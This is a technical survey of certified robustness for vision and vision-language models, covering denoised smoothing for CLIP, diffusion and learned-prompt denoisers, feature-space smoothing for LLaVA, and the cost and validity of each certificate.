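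The cache would suit a photo archive that people sort with constantly changing labels. It would not help a moderation service that applies one fixed list to a stream of new uploads, because every new image needs its own full run. The cache fails if the denoiser depends on the labels, for instance because it takes the class names as input or the defender retrains it for each list. If the defender trains the denoiser on one list and then freezes it, the cache stays valid, but accuracy on other lists may suffer. A new noise level or image encoder always requires a new cache.

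*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) removes the dependence on the label list in another way, by certifying the image embedding itself instead of a label.

### Converting the radii to ordinary pixels

The radii that Nirala and colleagues report are not comparable with the others in this field, because the team adds the noise and measures the radius after the image has been preprocessed for CLIP. This preprocessing subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. The divisors are 0.269 for red, 0.261 for green and 0.276 for blue, according to Hugging Face's *clip-vit-base-patch32 / preprocessor_config.json*, the settings file for one of the models they tested.

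Dividing by these numbers makes a change to the image up to 3.8 times longer. A radius that holds for every change on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale is therefore the reported radius multiplied by the smallest divisor, 0.261, so 0.58 becomes 0.15. For CIFAR-10 the radius is even smaller, because CLIP enlarges the images from 32 to 224 pixels per side. This makes a change spread over the whole image about seven times longer, so the radius in the original image would be roughly 0.02.

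The noise levels need the same conversion. The highest, σ = 1.0, is about 0.27 on the ordinary scale, close to the lowest level that Carlini and colleagues used on ImageNet. At that level, Modified-IRS saved almost no time. The conversion doesn't affect the savings from the cache, which don't depend on σ. Nirala and colleagues also certified CLIP directly on the ordinary pixel scale and found that its robustness there was very limited.

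### Certificates against other kinds of change

Since 2025, researchers have also certified CLIP against attacks other than pixel noise in the image being classified. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) considers few-shot classification, in which the user supplies a few labelled example images for each class. An attacker may replace up to T of these examples with anything.

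LeFCert scores each class by the test image's distance from the class's examples and from its text prompt. The weight on the text distance depends on how far the examples lie from the prompt. With ten examples per class, LeFCert can drop the four largest and four smallest example distances and use only the middle two. An attacker who controls three examples can then shift the score only as far as the neighbouring genuine distances allow. LeFCert computes the worst case for every way of dividing the T replacements among the classes, and certifies the answer if the predicted class is the same in all of them. The certificate uses no random noise and has no failure probability.

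With five classes and ten examples of each, LeFCert certified 92% of test images from a subset of ImageNet when T was 3. An earlier method that ignores the text prompts certified 70%. When T was 5, which is half the examples in one class, neither method certified any images. Each figure comes from only 50 test images.

LeFCert's guarantee covers arbitrary changes to a few examples, but it holds only if the test image is clean. Denoised smoothing instead covers small changes to the test image, assuming that nobody has tampered with the classifier.

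A variant called LeFCert-LD also limits the attacker to changes of length 0.1 in each poisoned example. It averages the embeddings of 1,000 copies that have been noised and then denoised, and the smoothing ensures that this average can move by at most 0.08 when σ = 1.0. LeFCert-LD certified 48% of the same kind of images at T = 7, compared with 8% without the denoiser, but the denoiser increased the running time from 51 seconds to 3,678. The bound applies to the exact average, and the certification algorithm does not account for the error from estimating it with 1,000 samples. That error could be as large as about 0.03, so the guarantee is incomplete.

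*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies CLIP against changes in meaning, such as a different shape, style or background. The user describes the change with two prompts, for example "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The prompts' text embeddings span a plane, and the method rotates the part of the image embedding that lies in this plane from the first description towards the second. Along this path, the lead of one class over another has the form A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C, where φ is the angle of rotation. Solving for where this lead is zero shows exactly where the answer changes. In one example, the answer stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then became "samosa".

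The calculation needs no noisy copies, but it certifies a path through CLIP's embeddings rather than a set of photographs, and a real change may follow a different path. On real image sequences, the prediction for how much of the path would keep the same answer was off by up to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the type of change.

Yang and colleagues also give a version that tolerates a mismatch of up to δ between matching image and text embeddings. The user chooses δ, and the proof can certify anything only if δ is below 1. Ren and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of images and of their correct class descriptions averaged 0.26, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.2. A δ large enough to cover CLIP's mismatch would therefore certify nothing. The method can still help a developer find changes that cause CLIP to make errors,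 but it gives no protection against an attacker, who doesn't have to follow the chosen path.

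## Denoisers for images outside their training data

The smoothing theorem holds with any denoiser, so a certificate stays valid even when the denoiser ruins the image. But the classifier may then mislabel the denoised copies in different ways, which splits the vote and leaves no certificate. If it gives them all the same wrong label, the certificate is useless because it guarantees only that the wrong label stays the same within the certified radius. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with a diffusion model and a classifier that were both trained on ImageNet. A zero-shot classifier also has to handle satellite images, diseased leaves and X-rays, and no single denoiser has been trained on everything users might submit.

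One-shot denoising depends on its training images because the network is trained to minimise squared error. The ideal output is therefore the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by how common they are in the training data. With little noise, only images close to the original are plausible, but heavier noise makes more images plausible and moves the average towards what the training images usually look like. A denoiser trained only on everyday photographs could therefore smooth away the spots that distinguish one leaf disease from another.

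### A super-resolution model as the denoiser

*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2024) replaced the ImageNet denoiser with a text-to-image model trained on a much wider range of images. Stable Diffusion and similar models don't fit the pipeline because they are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent, and the diffusion model removes noise from the latent. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, but after the encoder has processed a noisy image, the noise is no longer Gaussian with a known strength, so no timestep matches it. Adding the noise to the latent instead would certify distances between latents, which don't translate into pixel distances.

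Choi and colleagues therefore use DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels. One diffusion model generates a 64-by-64 image from text, and a super-resolution model enlarges it to 256 by 256. The super-resolution model takes a noisy version of the large image, plus an enlarged and noised copy of the small one as a guide. Choi and colleagues expected it to denoise well because it learns to reconstruct existing content rather than invent it.

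1. Add noise at level σ and find the matching timestep t, as in the 2022 pipeline.
2. Rescale the noisy image and feed it to both inputs, since there is no separate small picture.
3. Set the guide's timestep to t′ = k · t with k = 1.8, so that the model treats the guide as noisier than it is.
4. Leave the class name in the text prompt empty, because nobody knows the class yet.
5. Run the model once and subtract the estimated noise.

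The correction in step 3 has a large effect. The model is designed for a guide enlarged from a small picture, which lacks fine detail, but here the guide is a full-resolution image. A later timestep makes the model rely less on the guide's fine detail. With CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 14.3% for k = 0.5, 25.2% for k = 1 and 29.6% for k = 1.8. Choi and colleagues describe their method as using no data, but they chose k by checking CLIP's accuracy on a small set of ImageNet images. They used the same k for every other dataset, so the tuning probably gave them little advantage there.

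A certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies at α = 0.001 and takes about four minutes on four A100s, or 16 GPU-minutes. At the reported prediction speed on the same hardware, 5.14 seconds for 400 copies, it would take only about nine GPU-minutes. The wider training doesn't reduce the compute needed for certification by either estimate, since the ImageNet pipelines timed earlier took between four and nine GPU-minutes.

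### Adapting the models with class names alone

The text-to-image model can also generate training images for a task from only its list of classes. Choi and colleagues generate one image per class and fine-tune the denoiser on these images with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a text-to-image model a new subject from a few examples. DreamBooth ties the new material to a meaningless word, "sks", which then replaces the empty class name in the prompt. They also add a loss that is lower when CLIP correctly classifies the denoised images. Finally, they freeze the denoiser and fine-tune both of CLIP's encoders on the denoised images.

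On ImageNet, adapting the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 29.6% to 31.8%, and fine-tuning CLIP as well raised it to 34.2%. With four pictures per class instead of one, it reached 35.4%. Adapting the denoiser alone helped more on STL-10, a benchmark of everyday objects, raising certified accuracy at the same radius from 55.2% to 66.0%.

Generating a picture takes about two minutes on one A100, so generating one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 33 GPU-hours. The two rounds of fine-tuning add just over three GPU-hours. The defender completes both steps once per label list, before certifying any images, and the guarantee remains pointwise. However, adaptation ties the models to one label list, so only the unadapted version can reuse cached image embeddings across many lists.

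### Certified accuracy of CLIP

The smoothed CLIP ViT-B/32 certified 9.8% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without a denoiser, 30.2% with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and 29.6% with the unadapted text-to-image model. The adapted text-to-image model reached 34.2%, but its four-point lead over the ImageNet model comes from fine-tuning that the ImageNet pipeline didn't receive. The tests used only about 500 images per dataset.

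The table shows the adapted pipeline's certified accuracy in percent. The columns for radius 0 and 0.5 use σ = 0.25, and the last column uses σ = 0.5. The eight datasets in the second row cover everyday objects, scenes, cars, food, pets, flowers and textures.

| Images | CLIP without smoothing | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.2 | 53.4 | 34.2 | 20.6 |
| Average of eight datasets | 70.3 | 66.1 | 44.5 | 31.4 |
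| Crop disease | 20.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Satellite (EuroSAT) | 42.6 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Skin lesions | 27.3 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The average is 44.5%, but results range from 23.0% for textures to 66.0% for STL-10. On the specialised images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is very low. The pipeline scores 11.0% on EuroSAT, which is hardly better than giving every image the same answer. That would score about 10% at any radius, because EuroSAT has ten classes of similar size.

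Smoothing preserves most of CLIP's plain accuracy on these images, and on skin lesions the adapted version exceeds it. But certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires about 98% of the noisy copies to get the same label, and on these images too few of them often do. On ImageNet and the eight general datasets, about two-thirds of the images that the pipeline certified at radius 0 also reached 0.5. The share was only 28% for satellite images, 26% for crop disease and 17% for skin lesions.

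When Choi and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier with changes of length 0.5, it still classified 29.0% of the satellite images correctly, so the true robustness is between 11.0% and 29.0%.

They also report that their method lowers CLIP's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 58.2% to 57.6%. The 57.6% includes images on which the vote abstained but the base classifier was right by itself. A service that answered when the vote abstained would give those answers without any guarantee.

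### How much of the gap comes from CLIP

CLIP's 30.2% is far below BEiT's 71.1% with the same ImageNet denoiser. Choi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with this denoiser, which helps separate the causes of the gap. All figures are for ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

| Classifier | Without smoothing | Certified at radius 0 | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 88.6 | 82.8 | 71.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 67.4 | 49.2 |
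| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 30.2 |

CLIP trails BEiT by 41 points at radius 0.5 and by 30 points on clean images, so clean accuracy accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in points. The rest arises because CLIP loses 28 points between clean images and radius 0.5, while BEiT loses 17.5. In proportional terms, clean accuracy explains only about half of the gap, because CLIP keeps just 52% of its clean accuracy at radius 0.5 and BEiT keeps 80%. Clean accuracy also accounts for 16 of the 19 points between CLIP and the ResNet-50, or about half of that gap in proportional terms.

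The choice of denoiser explains very little of the gap on ImageNet. Replacing the ImageNet denoiser with the unadapted text-to-image model changed the result by less than a point for CLIP and about two points for the ResNet-50. Even with a perfect denoiser that restored every noisy copy exactly, CLIP ViT-B/32 would have a certified accuracy of 58.2%, still 13 points below BEiT.

Choi and colleagues didn't test a classifier trained on satellite or skin images, so there is no such comparison for the specialised images. The split votes could come from CLIP's poor ability to distinguish the classes or from details that the denoiser removed. In either case, CLIP's low accuracy on clean images limits the certified accuracy. A larger encoder raises clean accuracy somewhat. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which tests defences without certificates, reports a clean accuracy of 35.9% for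 CLIP ViT-B/32 and 46.8% for the larger ViT-L/14 on a group of domain-specific datasets.

Denoisers have changed less than encoders in this line of work. Shpilevskiy and colleagues still used the 2021 ImageNet diffusion model in 2025, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* trains its own small denoiser of about 10 million parameters. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) presents a compact network that needs no information about the noise level. The network was trained on noise up to σ = 0.25 but still recovered edges and repeated patterns at σ = 0.78, with a typical error of about 0.1 per pixel value. This shows that it can handle unfamiliar noise levels, but not that it can handle unfamiliar subjects, and a low pixel error doesn't guarantee that a classifier will still recognise the image.

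### Training the classifier on worst-case noise

Denoising changes images even when they resemble the training data, because the denoiser never estimates the noise exactly. Hedayatnia and colleagues call the result a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it trained on. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images reduces the problem, but randomly drawn noise seldom produces the most misleading ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for bad noise during training:

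min over φ of E [ max over ε of −log f_φ(x̂(ε))_y ]

Here φ stands for the classifier's parameters, x̂(ε) is the denoised image that results from noise ε, and f_φ(·)_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. Finding the true maximum would take too much compute, so the method takes one step towards it.

1. Draw random noise, add it to a training image and denoise the result.
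2. Compute how the classifier's loss would change with each component of the noise.
3. Move every component a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Denoise the image again with the altered noise, and train the classifier to give the correct label.

This method alters the defender's own noise, much as ordinary adversarial training alters the image. Certification still uses fresh Gaussian noise and a fixed classifier, so the guarantee is as sound as before.

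Without fine-tuning, their ImageNet classifier certified 62% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 68% after fine-tuning with random noise and 74% with worst-case noise. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence because they come from 500 images instead of 100. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.2% without fine-tuning to 57.0% with random noise and 62.8% with worst-case noise. Most of this gain therefore comes from fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, and a smaller part comes from using worst-case noise. The worst-case version also lowered the best plain accuracy from 79.0% to 76.4%.

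This remedy needs labelled images and access to the classifier's weights, so it doesn't directly suit a zero-shot model that must handle new kinds of images. The nearest equivalent is the fine-tuning by Choi and colleagues, which uses generated images instead of real ones. The two methods could naturally be combined by searching for worst-case noise on generated images, but neither team tested this. The combination would work only as well as the text-to-image model depicts each class, and it may depict rare crop diseases poorly.

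### Segmentation, depth and retrieval

*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much useful information denoising removes for tasks other than classification. It tested DINOv2, a family of general-purpose image encoders from Meta, with a separate output network for each task. The denoiser was the 2021 ImageNet diffusion model at timesteps 10 and 396, which correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0. The table gives the results for the largest encoder on clean, unattacked images.

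| Task and measure | No denoising | σ ≈ 0.02 | σ ≈ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 97.5 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions (%) | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Image retrieval, average precision (%) | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 |

The depth error grew by 57%. Belousov and colleagues report losses of 14% to 33% on the other tasks, although their results for clean images imply at most 27%. Larger encoders lost about as much as smaller ones. In one example, denoising removed a boat, and the segmentation map was empty.

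Low noise kept the encoders useful but didn't stop the attacks, the strongest of which cut classification accuracy to 2.2%. High noise stopped every attack tested. The paper concludes that the trade-off between security and usefulness remains unresolved.

That conclusion rests on two extreme noise levels. The best ImageNet certificates at radius 0.5 use σ = 0.25, where BEiT loses about six points of plain accuracy, but Belousov and colleagues tested nothing between 0.02 and 1.0. They also ran each task on a single denoised image instead of taking a vote over many copies, and they computed no certificates. Their attack could change every pixel value by up to 3 grey levels, for a total L2 distance of up to 4.6. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible certified radius is about 0.08 at the low noise level and 3.2 at the high one, so no certificate would have covered the full attack. The experiment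 is therefore better evidence about lost detail than about the value of certificates.

Results from medical imaging are more encouraging. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) puts the same ImageNet diffusion model in front of networks that outline organs and lesions. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so the method takes a separate vote for each pixel across noisy copies of the image, and a statistical correction limits the chance of an error anywhere in the image. The paper certifies only a radius of 0.67σ, so 100 noisy copies are enough. It measures quality with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions match exactly.

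On chest X-rays, their best network had a certified Dice score for the lungs of 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 0.90 at σ = 1.0. For the thin clavicles, it fell from 0.78 to 0.28. These scores leave out pixels on which the vote abstained, which made up 12% of the image in the worst of these cases. On skin lesions, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.77. The denoiser had trained on ordinary photographs, so denoising can work on unfamiliar subjects, but it preserves large shapes better than small structures.

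The result also depends on the network that segments the denoised images. On another set of chest X-rays at σ = 1.0, with the same denoiser, two networks scored 0.89 and 0.90 for the lungs, while a third scored 0.04. For segmentation outside medicine, *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an average gain of 21 points in certified pixel accuracy over earlier methods.

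### Learned prompts in place of a denoiser

A zero-shot classifier can also adapt to noise through its text input. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) keeps both encoders of a medical CLIP-style model frozen and replaces the words around each class name with trained vectors, which needn't correspond to real words. The few-shot version trains these vectors on 16 labelled images per class with Gaussian noise added, so that the class embeddings move closer to the embeddings of noisy images.

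The zero-shot version needs no labels and learns from the test image. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image, averages the predicted class probabilities, and updates the prompt vectors with one training step to make the averaged prediction more confident. The full method, PromptSmooth, combines both versions. The table gives PLIP's certified accuracy, in percent, on microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes. PLIP is a version of CLIP for such images.

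| Method | Radius 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts, no denoiser | 49.4 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Few-shot prompts | 78.2 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| Few-shot and zero-shot combined | 81.8 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

After 40 seconds of prompt training, a certificate took 1.9 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds for the diffusion pipeline. The few-shot results are valid certificates because the prompts stay fixed once training ends. Their lead over the denoiser is large at small radii and disappears at radius 1.0. The comparison favours the few-shot prompts because the diffusion pipeline received no labelled images. Labelled examples helped even without noise, and prompts trained only on clean images certified 66.7% at radius 0.1.

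The zero-shot and combined results aren't valid certificates for the system as described. The smoothing theorem requires the same base classifier for every image within the radius. Here the prompts depend on the image, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the classifier. A certificate computed with the clean photograph's prompts doesn't cover the prompts learned from the altered one. Sun and colleagues had to certify their choice of σ for the same reason.

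Training for confidence on the test image also pushes the votes towards agreement, whether or not the shared answer is right. On a two-class set of chest X-rays for COVID, the zero-shot version had a plain accuracy of 50.2% and a reported certified accuracy of 49.8% at radius 0.75. On a three-class pneumonia set, the figures were 33.4% and 33.2%. A classifier would get similar scores by giving nearly every image the same answer, if the classes are about equally common. Such a classifier would be no more useful to a doctor than the diffusion pipeline, which certified only 1% of images at that radius on both sets.

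The zero-shot idea could be made sound by moving the prompt update inside the base classifier, so that each noisy copy gets prompts learned from that copy alone. The theorem would then apply again, because the whole procedure would be one fixed function. But a certificate would need 10,000 separate prompt updates, each with its own batch of noisy images, which would remove most of the speed advantage.

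## Certifying the image features that a multimodal model reads

Most of the certificates so far cover a label, so every new task needs a new one. A vision-language model uses the same image features to write captions, answer questions and sort pictures, so a guarantee on those features might cover all of these tasks. *REaaS* (2023) proposed an early form of this idea, a cloud service that runs one shared encoder and lets clients certify their own classifiers built on it. *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models. Its method, Feature-Space Smoothing, averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of the image and limits how much an attacker can change the direction of that average.

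The language model then runs only once per image. If the denoiser takes t_d seconds per copy, the encoder t_e and the language model t_l, the cost is

time = N × (t_d + t_e) + t_l

Xia and colleagues timed captions from LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, on an RTX A6000. A caption took 0.53 seconds with one noisy copy of the image and 4.04 seconds with 64, so each extra copy added about 56 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about nine minutes. Running the whole model 10,000 times, one copy after another, would take an hour and a half.

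### A bound on the average feature vector

Let f(x) be the encoder's feature vector for an image x, scaled to length one. The smoothed encoder f̂(x) is the average of f(x + η), where η is Gaussian noise at level σ. The bound depends on the Gaussian robustness score, which measures how well the features of the clean image survive noise:

S(x) = ½ · (1 + average of cos(f(x + η), f(x)))

A score of 1 means that noise never changes the direction of the features. At 0.5, the noisy features are on average unrelated to the clean ones. If an attacker turns x into x′ with a change of length ε or less, the theorem guarantees

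cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

The proof extends the ordinary smoothing theorem, which scores each noisy copy 1 if it is classified as the winning class and 0 otherwise. The same argument works for any score between 0 and 1, including the rescaled cosine in S. Moving the image by ε can lower Φ⁻¹ of the average score by at most ε/σ. Undoing the rescaling gives the inner product of f̂(x′) and f(x). Dividing by the length of f̂(x′), which is at most one, cannot lower a positive value. The proof therefore fails for negative bounds, but those would be useless anyway.

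Suppose the noisy features have an average cosine of 0.90 with the clean ones, so that S = 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(S) = 1.645. An attack of length σ lowers Φ⁻¹(S) to 0.645, which gives a lower bound of 0.48 on the cosine, so the attacked features may point up to 61 degrees away from the clean ones. The bound is 0.75 for an attack half as long and zero for one of length 1.645σ.

Smoothing limits how far a change to the input can move the features, a guarantee that an ordinary encoder lacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out that without such a limit, a certified radius among feature vectors gives no information about the input. But a stable encoder isn't necessarily useful, since one that returned the same vector for every image would have a perfect stability score of 1.

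### A small denoiser and a correction

Noise disturbs the features of most pretrained encoders, which keeps S low. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder frozen and add a denoiser before it and a "smoothness mapper" after it, which corrects the features.

Training starts with the denoiser, which learns to restore the clean pixels and to produce an image whose features match those of the clean original. The mapper then learns to bring the features of the denoised copies closer to the clean features. It consists of three small blocks, and the size of its correction depends on the noise level. One further penalty keeps the mean and spread of the features close to their usual values. Another discourages any correction when there is no noise, because the mapper might otherwise distort features that the language model can already read.

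The training set has 5,000 unlabelled images, including medical images, cartoons and ordinary photographs. Xia and colleagues describe the method as training-free because the vision-language model stays unchanged, but the module needs training. They trained a separate module for each of three encoders. The modules also helped adversarially trained versions of those encoders without further training.

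The first version of the method, from January 2026, used a fine-tuned ImageNet diffusion model as its denoiser. A much smaller network, with 44 million parameters, did nearly as well. With this network and four noisy copies, LLaVA classified 87.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 88.8% for the diffusion model. Each extra copy took 43 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, instead of the diffusion model's 121. The small network probably suffices because it only has to remove noise and preserve the information the encoder uses, whereas a diffusion model can also generate images. The revised version uses an even smaller denoiser.

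Certification is still slow with a smaller denoiser. Each copy takes 56 milliseconds on the RTX A6000, the same as Zhang and colleagues measured on that GPU for the full diffusion model with a ResNet-50. LLaVA's image encoder is much larger than a ResNet-50, and its extra running time offsets the time saved by the smaller denoiser.

### Certified similarity and sampling error

Xia and colleagues computed the bound for CLIP ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet images, using 1,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives the average bound for attacks of different lengths and the average radius within which the bound stays above 0.5.

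| Noise level σ | Module | ε = 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Radius for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no | 0.828 | 0.623 | −0.06 | – | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.975 | 0.920 | 0.553 | – | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.717 | 0.586 | 0.253 | −0.132 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.846 | 0.649 | 0.89 |

The module helps a great deal, especially at the higher noise level. Most of the improvement there comes from the mapper, which alone raised the average radius from 0.33 to 0.71.

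These figures are estimates of the bound, because they use the sample average of the cosines instead of the true average, with no safety margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average of bounded values, gives a simple margin. At a failure probability of 0.001, the defender would subtract 0.059 from S with 1,000 copies and 0.019 with 10,000. For a typical image in the last row, this would cut the bound at ε = 0.5 from 0.846 to about 0.38 with 1,000 copies, or 0.65 with 10,000. A margin that accounts for how little the cosines vary would probably be much smaller, so the problem is fixable. The revised version uses 10,000 copies and adds two other image encoders, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, but still gives no confidence bound for S.

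### When similar features guarantee the same label

A bound on the cosine fixes a label only if every feature vector that satisfies the bound gets that label. Suppose the model compares the features with one vector per class, as CLIP does with its prompts. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a rival, measured as the difference between their cosines with the clean features, and let ρ be the cosine between the two class vectors. The rival cannot win if the bound exceeds

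γ = √(1 − m²/(2(1 − ρ)))

Here γ is the highest cosine between the clean features and any vector on the boundary between the two classes. The bound must exceed γ for every rival class. The same test can certify the top caption retrieved for an image. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) had already used a smoothed encoder to certify the nearest match in image retrieval.

γ is 0.71 even if the features coincide exactly with the winning class vector and the rival is at right angles to it, so a guaranteed cosine of 0.5, the threshold for the radii in the table, would not be enough to fix the label. CLIP's prompts tend to resemble one another, which raises the requirement. With two prompts at a cosine of 0.8 and a lead of 0.05, the bound would have to exceed 0.997. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, the median lead was 0.005, which would require 0.99997. None of the averages in the table are close to either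 figure.

The revised version's label certificates on ImageNet cover only 50 classes and use a trained classification head. Training can move the class vectors further apart, which lowers γ. The results therefore don't show that the method would work for a zero-shot classifier with 1,000 prompts.

For labels, ordinary voting usually certifies more from the same noisy copies than the cosine bound does. If the winning class's score leads by only 0.005 on each of 10,000 copies, the vote is still unanimous and certifies a radius of about 3.2σ. The cosine bound may certify nothing for the same image, because it has to allow for the features turning in any direction. With stored embeddings, a defender can also recount the votes for each new label list in seconds. The cosine bound is therefore most attractive for tasks without a fixed set of answers, although it is also hardest to interpret there.

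### What a defender can compute from the received image

The theorem uses S(x) and f(x), both computed from the clean image x. A researcher running a benchmark has that image, but a deployed service may have only the attacked version x′.

The service can still apply the theorem at x′ to bound the cosine between f(x′) and the smoothed features of any nearby image, including the clean original. But f(x′) is a poor reference because an attacker can easily manipulate the output of the unsmoothed encoder. If noise undoes the attack, f(x′) will differ from the features of the noisy copies, so S(x′) will be low and the bound will be weak. Even a high score allows a large difference between the smoothed features of x′ and those of the clean image. With S(x′) = 0.95 and ε = σ, f(x′) could be 26 degrees from f̂(x′) and 61 degrees from the smoothed features of the clean image. The two sets of smoothed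 features could therefore be 87 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.05.

The proof works for any fixed vector of length one, so the defender can choose a better reference by averaging the features of a first batch of noisy copies and taking the direction of that average. The defender then computes the score from a fresh batch. This would limit how far the clean image's smoothed features can lie from a reference that the defender has.

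Two earlier methods also work from the received image. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for every image, an input change of length ε moves the smoothed feature vector by at most √(2/π) · ε/σ, or about 0.80 · ε/σ. The classifier picks the closest class prototype, which is the average feature vector of a few labelled examples. The certified radius is the distance from the smoothed features to the class boundary, multiplied by σ/0.80. For the two prompts with a cosine of 0.8, and the same lead of 0.05 in the smoothed features, the radius is about 0.10σ. This is small, but the cosine test would need a bound above 0.997 to certify anything.

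Pautov and colleagues also account for sampling error by using Hoeffding intervals for the distances to the prototypes and drawing noisy copies until the two closest classes are clearly separated. With α = 0.001 for each interval and five classes, the total failure probability is about 0.6%. The method abstained on at most 3.8% of test images. With a small network and batches of 10,000 copies, it took about half a second per image. Their published formula for the distance to the boundary divides by the square of the distance between the prototypes, when it should divide by the distance itself. If the prototypes are less than 1 apart, this error makes the radius too large.

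*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies many kinds of output, including images and the boxes that a face detector draws. The method returns the approximate centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. It then computes, with a failure probability of 0.01, how far an attack of a given length can move this centre. It works for any output with a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, at least approximately.

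This flexibility makes the guarantee looser and requires more computation. The certified distance is three times the radius of a ball that contains nearly all of the noisy outputs. The factor is ten for cosine distance, which obeys the triangle inequality only approximately. The default settings use 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and a million more for the certificate. The models that Kumar and Goldstein tested needed one to three minutes per input. LLaVA was measured at 56 milliseconds per copy, so it would need almost 16 hours to process the same number of copies.

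### Attacks on complete vision-language models

Xia and colleagues also attacked LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, to test smoothing in practice. The attacks alter an image so that its features resemble those of an unrelated target image. They could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, which allows a change with a total length of about 24 in a 224-by-224 image. The average certified radii in the table above are all below 1, so the measured results against these attacks are not guaranteed.

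The next table shows LLaVA's captions for 100 images under FOA, usually the strongest of the three attacks tested. FARE and TeCoA are adversarially trained versions of CLIP's image encoder. A language model scored how similar each output was to the target image's caption, and an attack succeeded if the score was high enough. The smoothed versions used four noisy copies and the module with the diffusion denoiser.

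| Image encoder | Cosine between attacked and clean features | Correct captions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.388 | 1% | 94% |
| Original, smoothed | 0.652 | 87% | 1% |
| FARE | 0.504 | 19% | 51% |
| FARE, smoothed | 0.656 | 35% | 29% |
| TeCoA | 0.674 | 21% | 37% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 0.789 | 39% | 20% |

Smoothing the original encoder raised OpenFlamingo's share of correct captions under the same attack from 1% to 69%. In the revised version, smoothing left LLaVA's accuracy on unattacked visual questions unchanged at 54%, while FARE lowered it to 49% and TeCoA to 38%. Smoothing protected less well against larger changes. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 32 grey levels, LLaVA with smoothing classified only 35.2% of images correctly and chose the attacker's class for 24.2%.

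These results may somewhat overstate the defence's robustness, because Xia and colleagues ran the attacks in their original configurations, which other researchers had designed for models without this defence. An attacker who optimised the image against the denoiser, the mapper and the noise together might succeed more often.

The theorem describes the exact average over all possible noise, but the language model reads an average of only four noisy copies, or eight in the revised version. In one test of the revised version, the cosine under attack was 0.562 with four copies, 0.590 with eight and 0.609 with 64. A guarantee for the features the model reads would have to account for the error from averaging so few copies.

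The captions also show that a high cosine doesn't ensure a correct answer. Smoothed TeCoA had a cosine of 0.789 and still gave mostly wrong captions, while the smoothed original encoder had a cosine of 0.652 and got 87% right. Xia and colleagues attribute the poor results of FARE and TeCoA partly to adversarial training, which shifts the features away from those the language model was trained on. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the cosine measures how much the features changed but not whether the language model can still use them.

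Small details are also difficult to protect, because a vision-language model usually reads a series of vectors for different parts of the image. If all the vectors have the same length and the guarantee is a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 over the whole series, an attacker could reverse the direction of 5% of the vectors without violating the guarantee. If those vectors describe the number on a road sign, the model could misread the sign.

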